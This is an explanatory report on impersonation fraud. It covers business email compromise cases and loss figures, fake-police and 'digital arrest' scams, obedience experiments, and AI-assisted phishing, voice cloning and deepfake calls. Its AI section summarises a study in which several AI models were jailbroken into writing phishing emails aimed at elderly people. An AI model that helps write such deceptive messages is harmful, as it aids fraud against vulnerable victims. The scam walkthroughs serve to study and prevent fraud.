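In the property version, the victim is often a private buyer. Shortly before the sale closes, the buyer gets an email that seems to come from their lawyer or title company (the firm that handles the transfer of ownership) and says where to wire the money. Buyers have rarely paid these firms before, so they have no account number on file to compare, and they are afraid of losing the house if they pay late. The fraud can also target later payments in a sale. In December 2023, a company involved in property sales reported that intruders in its system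 had used false wiring instructions to obtain more than $1 million meant to pay off people's mortgages, according to *U.S. Attorney's Office forfeits cryptocurrency and helps victims of business email compromise* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington).

### How Google and Facebook paid the wrong Quanta

In the best-documented large case, a Lithuanian named Evaldas Rimasauskas helped take more than $120 million from two American internet companies between about 2013 and 2015. *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, does not name the companies or the supplier impersonated in the scheme. Quanta Computer of Taiwan later identified itself as the supplier, and a Lithuanian court named the victims as Google, which lost $23 million, and Facebook, which lost $99 million (Fortune, 2017).

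Rimasauskas first registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the Taiwanese manufacturer. The Latvian company's registered address was an apartment building in Daugavpils, according to the Latvian broadcaster LSM. He then opened accounts in that company's name at banks in Latvia and Cyprus.

Next, employees and agents of Google and Facebook received emails that appeared to come from Quanta's staff and asked them to send what they owed Quanta to the accounts in Latvia and Cyprus. Both companies regularly did multimillion-dollar business with Quanta, so the goods and debts were genuine. The destination of the money was the only false information, so a clerk who compared the invoice with the order would have found nothing wrong, and a manager would have been right to approve the payment.

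Once the money arrived, Rimasauskas had it wired on quickly to accounts in Latvia, Cyprus, Slovakia, Lithuania, Hungary and Hong Kong. To explain such large sums to the banks, he gave them forged invoices, contracts and letters with false company stamps and what seemed to be the signatures of the victims' executives. In the prosecutors' account, the forged invoices were for the banks, although the case is often described as a false-invoice fraud. The scheme therefore needed two impersonations, one of Quanta to deceive Google and Facebook, and another of those two companies to deceive the banks.

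Lithuanian authorities arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017 and sent him to New York that August. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, and in December 2019 Judge George Daniels sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. The restitution was about a fifth of what the companies had sent, which roughly fits Facebook's statement in Fortune (2017) that it had recovered most of its money soon after the fraud.

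The payee-name check would have been little use here. Portland's treasurer became suspicious because the names differed, but Rimasauskas had made sure they matched by lawfully taking the name Quanta Computer. The check would have confirmed only that the account holder had that name. A clerk might still have questioned why a Taiwanese manufacturer had started banking in Latvia and Cyprus.

### What companies report losing

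The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* gives the most widely quoted figures. IC3 is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where anyone can report an online crime.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

BEC made up about 2.5 per cent of all complaints in 2025 but nearly 15 per cent of all losses, and only investment fraud cost more. By comparison, the average complaint about phishing or spoofing involved a loss of around $1,100. BEC is expensive because its victims routinely send large sums and employ staff to do so. Wire transfers and payments over ACH, the US network for transfers between bank accounts, made up 86 per cent of the payment methods BEC victims reported.

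Complaints rose by 16 per cent in 2025 and losses by 10 per cent, but it is unclear how much of the increase was additional fraud. Reporting is voluntary, and embarrassed companies may not report. Some victims file twice, and the FBI removes duplicate losses where it can. It also assigns each complaint a single crime type, so the BEC figures exclude a home buyer's loss if it is classified as real estate fraud. The averages are sensitive to a few large thefts, since one loss of $6 million equals about 50 average ones.

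The complaints also leave out most of the attempts that failed. The published losses could be the same whether staff refused two false requests or a hundred for every one they honoured. The figures therefore don't show what share of false requests staff accept, and a company can't use them to judge whether its own staff are unusually easy to fool.

### Getting the money back

Unlike disclosed data, a fraudulent payment can sometimes be stopped. The FBI set up a Recovery Asset Team in 2018 to do this through a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. When a victim reports a transfer, the team asks the receiving bank to freeze the funds. If the money has already moved on, and the victim or bank knows where, the team can ask the next bank to freeze it. For accounts abroad, the team works with the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and the FBI's overseas offices. The FBI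 also tells victims to ask their own bank for a recall immediately.

In 2025, the team used the procedure in 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take, or 58 per cent. This is not a recovery rate for BEC, because the incidents also included technical-support scams and account takeovers, and frozen money still has to be returned to its owner. Even if every incident had been BEC, the total would have equalled only 16 per cent of that year's BEC complaints. The incidents were also unusually large, averaging almost $300,000, and victims who discover the theft after the money has gone are probably underrepresented.

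One recovery in 2025 depended on an earlier victim. That March, a property buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million after receiving false instructions from a title company's email. The Recovery Asset Team had the receiving account frozen and learned that other victims had paid into it, and that its owner was himself a victim whom the fraudsters had deceived into forwarding $1 million to Hong Kong.

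In April, the FBI's Portland office told the team about a city government in Oregon that had lost more than $6 million. The team searched its records and found that the money had gone to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the city's bank whether the wire instructions were valid. They were not, and the city's bank issued a recall.

In another Portland case, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025), someone posing as a contractor's employee got into a payment system in February and changed the contractor's bank details. Peel (2025), in *City Recovers $6.7 Million From Scam That Targeted the Water Bureau*, describes a lawsuit in which the city instead alleged that the impostor had manipulated its staff into making the change. The city did not notice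 the problem until its bank, Wells Fargo, alerted it.

The official accounts also differ on how the money was recovered. The FBI describes a recall by the bank, while prosecutors say agents seized $6,748,680 under a warrant on 16 April, when it was still in the receiving account. Both may be right if the recall request had not yet returned the money. The city received it in late August. In 2022, by contrast, Portland's $1.4 million went to an East Coast account and disappeared before anyone knew of the fraud. Portland had to pay the nonprofit again and expected about $500,000 from its insurance.

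Who contacts the receiving bank can matter too. In another case in 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email sent in their lawyers' names. They told their bank, and the lawyers tried several times to reach the receiving bank without success. After the buyers filed a complaint with IC3, the FBI's team contacted the receiving bank, which replied that the full sum was still there and on hold. Banks also have to worry that a demand to freeze a customer's account comes from an impostor, so it is not surprising that the FBI got a reply when the lawyers had not.

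### Whether the usual controls reduce losses

Auditors and banks almost universally recommend dual approval, but no published trial or field study seems to have measured how much BEC loss it prevents. The case for it is mostly arithmetic. Let q be the chance that one approver misses a fraudulent request. If a second approver is equally fallible and judges independently, the chance that both miss it is q². If q is 20 per cent, the chance that both miss it is 4 per cent, a fivefold improvement.

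Independence is a strong assumption, however. The chance that both approvers miss the fraud is q multiplied by the probability that the second misses it given that the first has. If the second person trusts the first, the second probability is close to 1 and the result stays near 20 per cent. Portland's treasurer spotted the mismatch, but she then asked colleagues who were relying on the impostor. Dual approval probably helps most against a dishonest employee. Its value against an impostor depends on whether the second person looks at evidence that the first did not supply.

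Payee-name checks have more evidence behind them, mostly from Britain. The Payment Systems Regulator required the six largest banking groups there to introduce them in 2019, under the name Confirmation of Payee, and later extended the requirement to about 400 payment firms. *Specific Direction 17 (Confirmation of Payee)* (2026) reports figures from Pay.UK, which runs the service. Since the service launched, claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59 per cent, and losses to some types of fraud by 20 to 40 per cent. The fall in claims partly reflects honest typing errors. The fraud figure compares losses before and after the launch, without a control group, so other changes in banking or crime may explain some of the fall.

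Comparing banks that had the check with banks that did not could overstate its benefit, because if thieves open accounts elsewhere, the fraud they moved is counted as fraud prevented. The Payment Systems Regulator said in *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) that fraudulent money was increasingly going to firms without the check. Something similar may have happened in the Netherlands. According to Strategy&'s *IBAN-name check*, one bank there saw domestic invoice fraud fall significantly after it introduced name checks, while fraud moved to cross-border payments. Such a check might help a company a lot if it pays only domestic suppliers, but much less if it has suppliers abroad.

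Name checks also have gaps that matter especially to companies. One respondent to the British regulator's 2022 consultation asked for the checks to cover bulk payments, where a business sends its bank a file of many transfers at once, because customers were reporting significant fraud through them. According to SIX's *IBAN-Name Check*, the European version requires the payer's bank to warn of a mismatch but lets the payer go ahead anyway. A payer who has just heard a convincing explanation from the supposed supplier may well do so.

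The strongest field evidence comes from a rule that changed who pays for the fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower in the first year than in 2023. The rule applied to every firm at once, so again there was no control group. The evaluators attribute at least part of the fall to the rule because the fall was largest at firms that previously had the most fraud, though firms with an unusually bad record often improve anyway. The rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a city government or a large company still bears its own loss,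 and its bank has less reason to prevent it.

There is even less evidence on holding periods, which delay a payment to a new account or after a change of bank details. Frontier Economics left Britain's legislation on delayed payments out of its evaluation. The FBI's recoveries suggest that delay helps, because the team can freeze only money that has not yet disappeared. But a hold helps only if someone discovers the fraud before the hold ends. In Portland's first case, nobody discovered the fraud for three weeks, so a hold of a day or two would have made no difference unless someone had used the time to telephone the nonprofit.

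## Fake officials and why people obey them

Fraudsters who pose as police officers or government agents mostly target individuals, but the money has to leave through a bank, shop or other institution, whose staff are dealing with a real customer and don't know about the impostor. Psychologists have studied for decades why people obey strangers who seem to be in charge, and some of their findings also apply to employees who get requests from such strangers at work.

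### The course of a call

Most of these frauds follow the same stages: an accusation, a threat, isolation from anyone who could give advice, and then payment. The FBI's *Chinese Police Imposters Incorporate Aggressive Tactics to Target U.S.-Based Chinese Community* (2024) describes a version aimed mainly at Chinese students at American universities.

The student first gets a call, often from a spoofed number, from someone claiming to be from a phone company, a shop, a delivery service or the Chinese consulate. The caller says the student's details have turned up in a fraud investigation and pretends to transfer the call to a police department in China. A supposed officer then explains the charges, sends fake credentials and the photograph from the student's Chinese identity card, and threatens arrest.

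Next, the officer asks the student to accept 24-hour video and audio monitoring, saying that the case is sensitive or that the monitoring will help demonstrate innocence. The student must not discuss the case or look anything up online, and must report each day's activities. Finally, the officer demands a large transfer to a Chinese bank account as bail or proof of innocence. Some callers then make the student lie to relatives to get more money, or help defraud other Chinese students.

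An unexpected call from a Chinese detective would seem odd, but phone companies ring people all the time. By the time the detective comes on the line, an apparently separate organisation has vouched for him. *FBI Warns of Chinese-Language Phone Scam Targeting US Residents* (Truță, 2025) describes a variant in which the first caller pretends to be from an American health insurer and asks about a suspicious claim.

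The behaviour of the real authorities also makes the fraudsters more believable. According to the FBI's *Criminals Pose as Chinese Authorities to Target US-based Chinese Community*, the fraudsters exploit the Chinese government's widely publicised efforts to harass people living in the United States and get them to return. A student who checks whether China pursues people abroad will find that it does. *FBI warns Chinese national students in Philadelphia are being targeted* (Pradelli, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the FBI had identified more than 100 victims around Philadelphia alone.

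### India's "digital arrests"

Indians call a similar fraud "digital arrest", because the victim is supposedly in custody during a video call. Indian law has no such procedure. In August 2025, Naresh Malhotra, a 78-year-old retired banker in Delhi, took a call from someone who claimed to work for a mobile phone company and said terrorists had used his identity number. Malhotra described what followed in The Week's *'Hope my ordeal serves as warning' says ex-banker* (2025).

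A caller passed a former Delhi banker to supposed Mumbai police officers on WhatsApp, who warned that his family would become co-accused if he told them. They asked how much he had in the bank, got him to transfer it for "verification", and sent him a forged central bank certificate. Then they asked about his investments and offered to verify a quarter of them first. They also made him sign secrecy undertakings, according to NDTV's *Ex-Delhi Banker Loses 23 Crores In Digital Arrest* (2025). For more than a month he left home only to visit his banks, and he lost 230 million rupees (about $2.6 million).

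In September, the callers demanded another 50 million rupees in the name of the Supreme Court's registrar, payable to a private bank account. Malhotra replied that he would deposit the money directly with the court and surrender at a police station, and the calls stopped. He seems to have still half believed the accusation, but going to the court and the police in person would have tested the callers' claims, as a callback does.

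Legal knowledge offers little protection against fake officials. In the summer of 2026, a 90-year-old retired judge in Jaipur lost 25 million rupees to callers who said laundered money had reached his account, according to Outlook Money's *Digital Arrest Scam*. They told him to delete his messages and call records, which kept his family from noticing.

India's Supreme Court took up digital arrest fraud in 2025 after an elderly couple wrote to say they had lost 15 million rupees to fraudsters using forged Supreme Court documents, according to Business Standard (2025). Complaints fell from 123,672 in 2024 to 58,239 in 2025 and 16,377 in the first half of 2026, according to government figures in SCC Online's *From RBI SOPs to a Call "Kill Switch"* (2026). The fall may have levelled off. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026) reports 21,928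 complaints and losses of about $70 million in the first eight months of the year, which implies roughly 2,800 complaints a month in July and August, slightly more than the monthly average for the first half.

### What Americans report losing

In the United States, the FBI received 32,424 complaints of government impersonation in 2025, up 87 per cent from 17,367 in 2024, while internet crime complaints of all kinds rose by 17 per cent. Losses from government impersonation rose from $406 million to $798 million. The average loss barely changed, from about $23,000 to $25,000, so most of the increase in losses came from a larger number of victims. The complaint total includes people who received cloned-voice messages in the names of senior officials, according to MeriTalk (2026).

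The most recent figures, from the FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), are nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses from January 2025 to July 2026. If the FBI compiled this loss total the same way as its total for 2025, victims lost about as much in the first seven months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

| What the caller claims | Complaints, Jan 2025–July 2026 | Losses | Average |
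|---|---|---|---|
| Missed jury duty or court date | 6,833 | $36 million | $5,300 |
| Problem with a medical licence | 3,322 | $37 million | $11,000 |
| Case brought by foreign police or diplomats | 1,809 | $140 million | $77,000 |
| Expiring passport or licence | 496 | $348,000 | $700 |
| All government impersonation | 61,000 | $1.6 billion | $26,000 |

A very large fee for renewing a passport would look absurd, but nobody knows what avoiding extradition should cost. The foreign cases are probably the most expensive partly because victims are so isolated and can't easily check on an official overseas. As with business email compromise, the figures leave out most failed attempts.

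Many of the callers work in call centres in India. In 2025, the FBI and India's Central Bureau of Investigation carried out 13 joint operations that led to about 175 arrests. One operation shut down a network near Delhi whose members had posed as the US Drug Enforcement Administration and the Social Security Administration. Fraudsters inside India often pose as the Central Bureau of Investigation.

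### How banks and shops help without knowing it

Banks mainly check that the customer ordered a transfer, which doesn't stop these frauds because the victim did order it. A teller can ask what the payment is for, but the callers have usually told the victim not to discuss the case with the bank, and some stay on the phone throughout.

The judge in Jaipur lost his money through an account at one branch of the State Bank of India. When he went to another branch to withdraw a long-term savings deposit, the manager became suspicious, questioned him and stopped the transfer. The judge contacted his nephew, who went to the police. One conversation with an outsider ended the fraud, which suggests why callers work so hard to keep victims from talking to anyone else.

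Malhotra has asked the Supreme Court to make the banks restore his money, according to The Sunday Guardian's *Supreme Court notice to Centre, CBI on 'digital arrest' fraud plea* (2026). In August 2026, the court told India's central bank to adopt rules for temporary holds on accounts linked to fraud and to delay some payments. It also asked officials to study a "kill switch" that would cut off audio and video calls after a certain time. *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that in November the court gave banks 48 hours to release frozen money once an authority orders a refund. By August, a national scheme had returned money in 36,290 cases, but the average refund was only about 5,000 rupees (roughly $55).

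Shops become involved when callers tell victims to buy gift cards or put cash into a cryptocurrency kiosk, which converts banknotes into digital currency. A shop assistant sees only a customer spending their own money. Victims of all kinds of fraud reported losing $389 million through kiosks in 2025, up from $246 million in 2024, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). Other callers send a courier to collect gold or cash. The FBI received about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, with an average loss of $430,000. A dealer or bank had presumably handled most of that money shortly before the courier collected it.

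### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram's research on obedience also relied on an impostor. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for what he described as a study of memory at Yale University. A high-school biology teacher ran the sessions, playing a stern scientist in a grey technician's coat.

Each participant took the role of teacher and read word pairs to a "learner" strapped to a chair in the next room. For every mistake, the participant had to press the next of 30 switches on a machine marked from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part, and he received no shocks from the machine. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter gave one of four standard replies, ranging from "Please continue" to "You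 have no other choice, you must go on".

Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Yale students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1 per cent would reach 450. Many of the men sweated, trembled or laughed uncontrollably as they obeyed.

Milgram went on to run many variations, and the results differed greatly. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants obeyed to the end.

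| Variation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, but gives a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

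Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment in 2009. For ethical reasons he screened out vulnerable volunteers and stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Most of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. In Burger's main condition, 28 of 40 people (70 per cent) were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent, a difference that was not statistically significant. When 30 others first watched someone refuse, 63 per cent were still ready to go on. This makes Milgram's result with the two rebellious teachers look less reliable, though Burger used only one rebel.

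### Criticisms of Milgram

Some critics doubt that the participants believed the shocks were real. Milgram reported that nearly all of them did, and they rated the last shocks as extremely painful. But Haslam and colleagues point out that many participants seemed sceptical and that Milgram's own notes suggest some variations were hard to take seriously. Recordings also show that the experimenter often went well beyond his four replies, so he was arguing with some participants as well as giving them orders.

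*Manufacturing Pessimism* accepts that the experiments show situations influence behavior, but argues that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance and then reported the results selectively. His 1974 book covered only 18 of the 23 variations. The experiments have also drawn ethical objections. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, scholars who studied his archives found that participants were more distressed than he had suggested, and that he had explained less to them afterwards.

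Others accept the results but dispute that they are about obedience. The theory of engaged followership holds that people carried on because they believed in the experiment's scientific purpose. *Engaged followership and toxic science* reports that in interviews after the experiment, 11 of 46 participants volunteered that they had continued because it was important. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, Burger and two colleagues found in 2011 that participants became less likely to comply as the prods grew more forceful, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they were just following orders. Milgram, in *The Perils of Obedience*, thought many participants were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude if they stopped.

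These disputes matter more for psychology than for fraud prevention, because a fraudster can also badger people for hours and doesn't care whether they pay out of fear, politeness or public spirit. Some callers appeal to public spirit by asking the victim to help catch the "real" criminals.

### Uniforms and orders by telephone

Leonard Bickman tested the effect of a uniform on pedestrians in Brooklyn in *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974). In his first experiment, men dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped 153 people and told them to pick up a bag, give a stranger a dime for a parking meter, or move away from a bus stop. People obeyed the guard much more often than the milkman or the civilian, and there was no clear difference between those two. In a later version, the man gave the order about the dime and then walked around a corner, out of sight. Nearly everyone still obeyed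 the guard, while fewer than half obeyed the civilian.

A guard has no more right than a milkman to make a pedestrian pay for someone else's parking. The pedestrians apparently took the uniform as evidence of a general right to give orders and did not question whether that right covered this order. However, giving up a dime is an easy way to avoid an argument, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people respond to larger demands.

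A 1966 experiment by Charles Hofling and colleagues came closer to the situation of an office worker. A stranger calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 hospital nurses, each alone on a ward, and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone, and the drug was not on the approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them. The capsules contained only sugar. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

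Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson found almost the opposite in 1977. In their study, a doctor whose name the nurses recognised ordered a clearly excessive dose of Valium, a drug they knew well, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were prepared to give it. The familiar name should have made obedience more likely, so the nurses' knowledge of the drug and their access to colleagues probably explain most of the difference. The study did not test these two factors separately, and nurses may also have grown more willing to question doctors in the decade between the two studies.

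### What carries over to a phone call or an office

Participants in Milgram's experiments obeyed less when the experimenter was farther away. This suggests that orders given by telephone should be less effective, though the evidence is less direct than it looks because accounts of the procedure differ. Textbook accounts such as JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority* say the experimenter gave his orders by phone in the variation where 23 per cent obeyed, but Haslam and colleagues, who used Milgram's notes, say he left a number where participants could reach him. A more recent analysis, reported in Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), also finds that people obey more when the experimenter is near.

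Fake officials can partly make up for not being in the room by keeping the victim on the call. A student under constant video monitoring is in some ways more closely supervised than Milgram's participants were. Forbidding victims to talk to anyone also cuts them off from people who might disagree, such as a colleague on the ward or a suspicious bank manager.

In the variation most relevant to offices, someone else pressed the switch and 37 of 40 people carried on. An employee who discloses a customer's address, or approves one step of a payment, is similarly distant from any harm that follows. Employees could be harder to fool than Milgram's participants because they have done the job before, have colleagues and written rules, and can usually ask for time. Hofling's nurses also had rules, so rules alone are not enough. Rank and Jacobson's result suggests that an organisation should worry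 most about requests its staff have never seen before and must handle alone.

Haslam and colleagues also found that the prestige of the setting made no significant difference to obedience. It was only somewhat lower in a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, than at Yale, but it almost disappeared when nobody gave a clear instruction. An impostor may therefore gain more from sounding certain about what should happen next than from having an impressive letterhead.

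### The restaurant calls

For about a decade, a caller or callers posing as police officers persuaded managers of American restaurants to detain and search their employees. In 2005, Andrew Wolfson of the Louisville *Courier-Journal* reported about 70 cases in some 30 states. The caller typically said that a young employee had stolen something and asked the manager to search the employee before the police arrived.

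The best-known call, and one of the last, reached a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. A man calling himself Officer Scott told an assistant manager that an 18-year-old employee had stolen a purse, and claimed to have the restaurant's manager on another line. On his instructions, the assistant manager took the employee's clothes and held her in an office. When the assistant manager had to return to work, the caller told her to find others to keep watch. One was her fiancé, who sexually assaulted the employee at the caller's direction.

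The call lasted more than three hours. An employee refused to take part early on but did not alert anyone outside, and the call continued. It ended after a maintenance worker also refused. The assistant manager then phoned her boss, who had been asleep at home and had never spoken to any officer.

The fiancé went to prison, and the assistant manager received probation. A jury acquitted the man prosecutors accused of making the call. In 2007, another jury awarded the employee about $6 million from McDonald's. The company had known about earlier hoax calls, and she argued that it had failed to warn its staff properly.

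Unlike Milgram's participants, these managers could walk away, look up a number or ask a colleague at any time, and the harm was happening in front of them. The caller also used the managers' real authority. A teenager might have hung up on an unknown officer, but refusing her own boss in a locked office was much harder.

The cases cannot show how often people obey, because managers who hung up seldom made the news. A caller with a long list of restaurants needs only one manager to believe him, just as a sender of fake data requests needs only one insecure police email account.

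### The effect on genuine officials

The FBI now tells the public that officials will never call or text to demand payment or ask for personal or sensitive information. The payment rule is useful because people can apply it without working out who is calling. Indians can use the fact that no law provides for digital arrest in the same way. The rule about information is less reliable, because real detectives sometimes call victims and witnesses to ask personal questions.

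The FBI depends on people believing unexpected contacts from its agents. Its Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, identifies people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them. It notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78 per cent of whom had not known that they were victims. A stranger who claims to be from the FBI and wants to discuss a cautious person's savings sounds like a fraudster to that person. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved the people it notified $226 million, or about $60,000 each, which gives some idea of what a victim could lose by mistaking a real agent for a fake one.

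The problem also arises in person. In 2025, many US immigration officers made arrests in masks and plain clothes, which left bystanders few ways to verify who they were. In November, WIRED reported on an FBI bulletin about criminals who had posed as immigration officers to commit robberies, kidnappings and sexual assaults. The bulletin urged agencies to have their officers identify themselves and let people call a police station to confirm their identity. In June 2025, a man dressed as a police officer shot two Minnesota state legislators and their spouses at their homes, killing one of the legislators and her husband. During the search, police told nearby residents to call 911 before opening the door to an officer.

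These incidents show that criminals have exploited the appearance of police authority and that the police have had to change their advice. Neither the incidents nor the FBI's complaint figures show how many people now disbelieve genuine officers. Measuring that would require something like a record of how often people refuse real officers' calls before and after a well-publicised impersonation. Surveys of trust in the police would be a poor substitute, because someone who respects the police may still doubt that a caller is a police officer.

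## What AI tools add to impersonation

Most of the impostors described so far worked without artificial intelligence. AI tools can now do part of an impostor's work, including looking up the target, writing the messages, imitating a voice or face, and keeping a conversation going for weeks. Researchers have measured the effect well only for emails and recorded voices, and the evidence for the rest is mostly individual cases.

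### Research on the target and written messages

Spear phishing, which is phishing written for a particular recipient, used to take the sender a lot of time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that software could do all of the work. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Of those who got an ordinary spam email, 12 per cent clicked the link. The figure was 54 per cent both for emails by human experts and for emails that an AI tool had researched and written alone, and 56 per cent when a person could improve the tool's work.

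Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54 per cent result could also come from a true rate of 35 or 70 per cent. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person.

In a much larger later test, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Their software searched the web for each email address, summarised the results and used them to write a personalised message. It found public information about roughly half the staff.

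| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because most people who received the generic emails had no public profile, and such people clicked less. Among staff with a profile, about 7 per cent clicked the generic AI email and 5 per cent the generic human one. Compared with those groups, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of 1.5 to 2. It hardly helped with people who had the most information online, apparently because the software wrote vaguer emails when it had more material.

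The researcher who wrote emails by hand got clicks more than twice as often as the software, but spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The software cost about 3 cents per email, or 30 cents per click. On these figures, writing by hand makes more sense for a thief who needs one particular treasurer to click, and the software makes more sense if any of 3,000 employees would do.

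The 10 per cent figure is probably a minimum, because the university had warned its staff a week before the first emails went out and the researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few volunteers.

AI seems to write generic emails about as well as people do, so for these it mainly saves labour. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a university, in which AI-written emails posing as internal mail worked as well as those written by communications professionals. AI also lets fraudsters write fluently in languages they don't speak, which helps anyone posing as a foreign police force or supplier.

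Developers train their models to refuse to help with impersonation, with mixed results. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested six leading models of the time. Claude and GPT-5 were the most resistant, and each of the other four complied with one or more types of request at least 70 per cent of the time. The researchers then sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 clicked a link. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that AI did better than a human fraudster would have.

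AI helps less with forging documents, which were already easy to fake, but fraudsters use it to produce supporting material. The FBI has warned of criminals who pose as staff of its own complaint centre and use AI-generated videos and spoofed websites to deceive people who have already lost money.

### Cloned voices

In January 2024, thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire got a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A magician made the recording for $150, using a service that sold voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the same service to clone the voices of 220 people from short samples, and ran two experiments with 604 listeners.

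In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the speaker was the same. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the typical listener said "same" every time. When one was a clone of that person's voice, the typical listener said "same" 83 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for two different people with similar voices.

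The other 300 listeners knew that some clips were artificial and judged them one at a time. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices. An equally accurate employee who refused every caller who sounded artificial would turn away a third of genuine callers and accept about four in ten clones.

The clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones. The speakers were strangers to the listeners. Someone who has worked with a director for ten years might notice more, although familiarity could make them less likely to listen critically. Earlier studies, which used older cloning tools, found accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent.

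In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners to scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones, though they often felt confident. They took breathing and hesitation as proof of a human speaker, and labelled some real people as AI because they sounded flat. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also found that listeners tend to call clones human, though no more often than they do real voices. Training may not solve the problem quickly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief course changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

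### Video calls

The best-known video case cost Arup, a British engineering firm, about $25 million. In January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) reports that he suspected phishing, but a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues reassured him. He then made 15 transfers, which Dezeen reports went to five Hong Kong bank accounts. According to Prakash's *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (2024), he discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact, when he checked with head office.

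Everyone on the Arup call except the employee was fake, but police told reporters that the fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance, using footage from YouTube, and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim (HKFP, 2024). The case therefore isn't evidence that criminals in early 2024 could impersonate an executive in a live conversation. The employee had rightly been suspicious, but the recorded videos were enough to remove that suspicion.

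AI has allegedly been used for live impersonation in at least one case. The US Department of Justice says senior staff at a telecommunications company hid an employee's departure and collected his salary until 2025. When human resources asked for an exit interview by video, the senior staff allegedly had an impostor take the call, using an AI program to show the employee's face.

The largest set of cases involves faked voices as well as faces. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men over a scheme that took at least $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. Kapko (2026), in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, describes the alleged method. Someone posing as the chief executive told an accounting employee about a confidential deal, and the employee had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The employee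 then contacted a second impostor, posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who said the deal was real. Victims included two hospital systems and a bank. Lawyers for one of the accused say he had no involvement.

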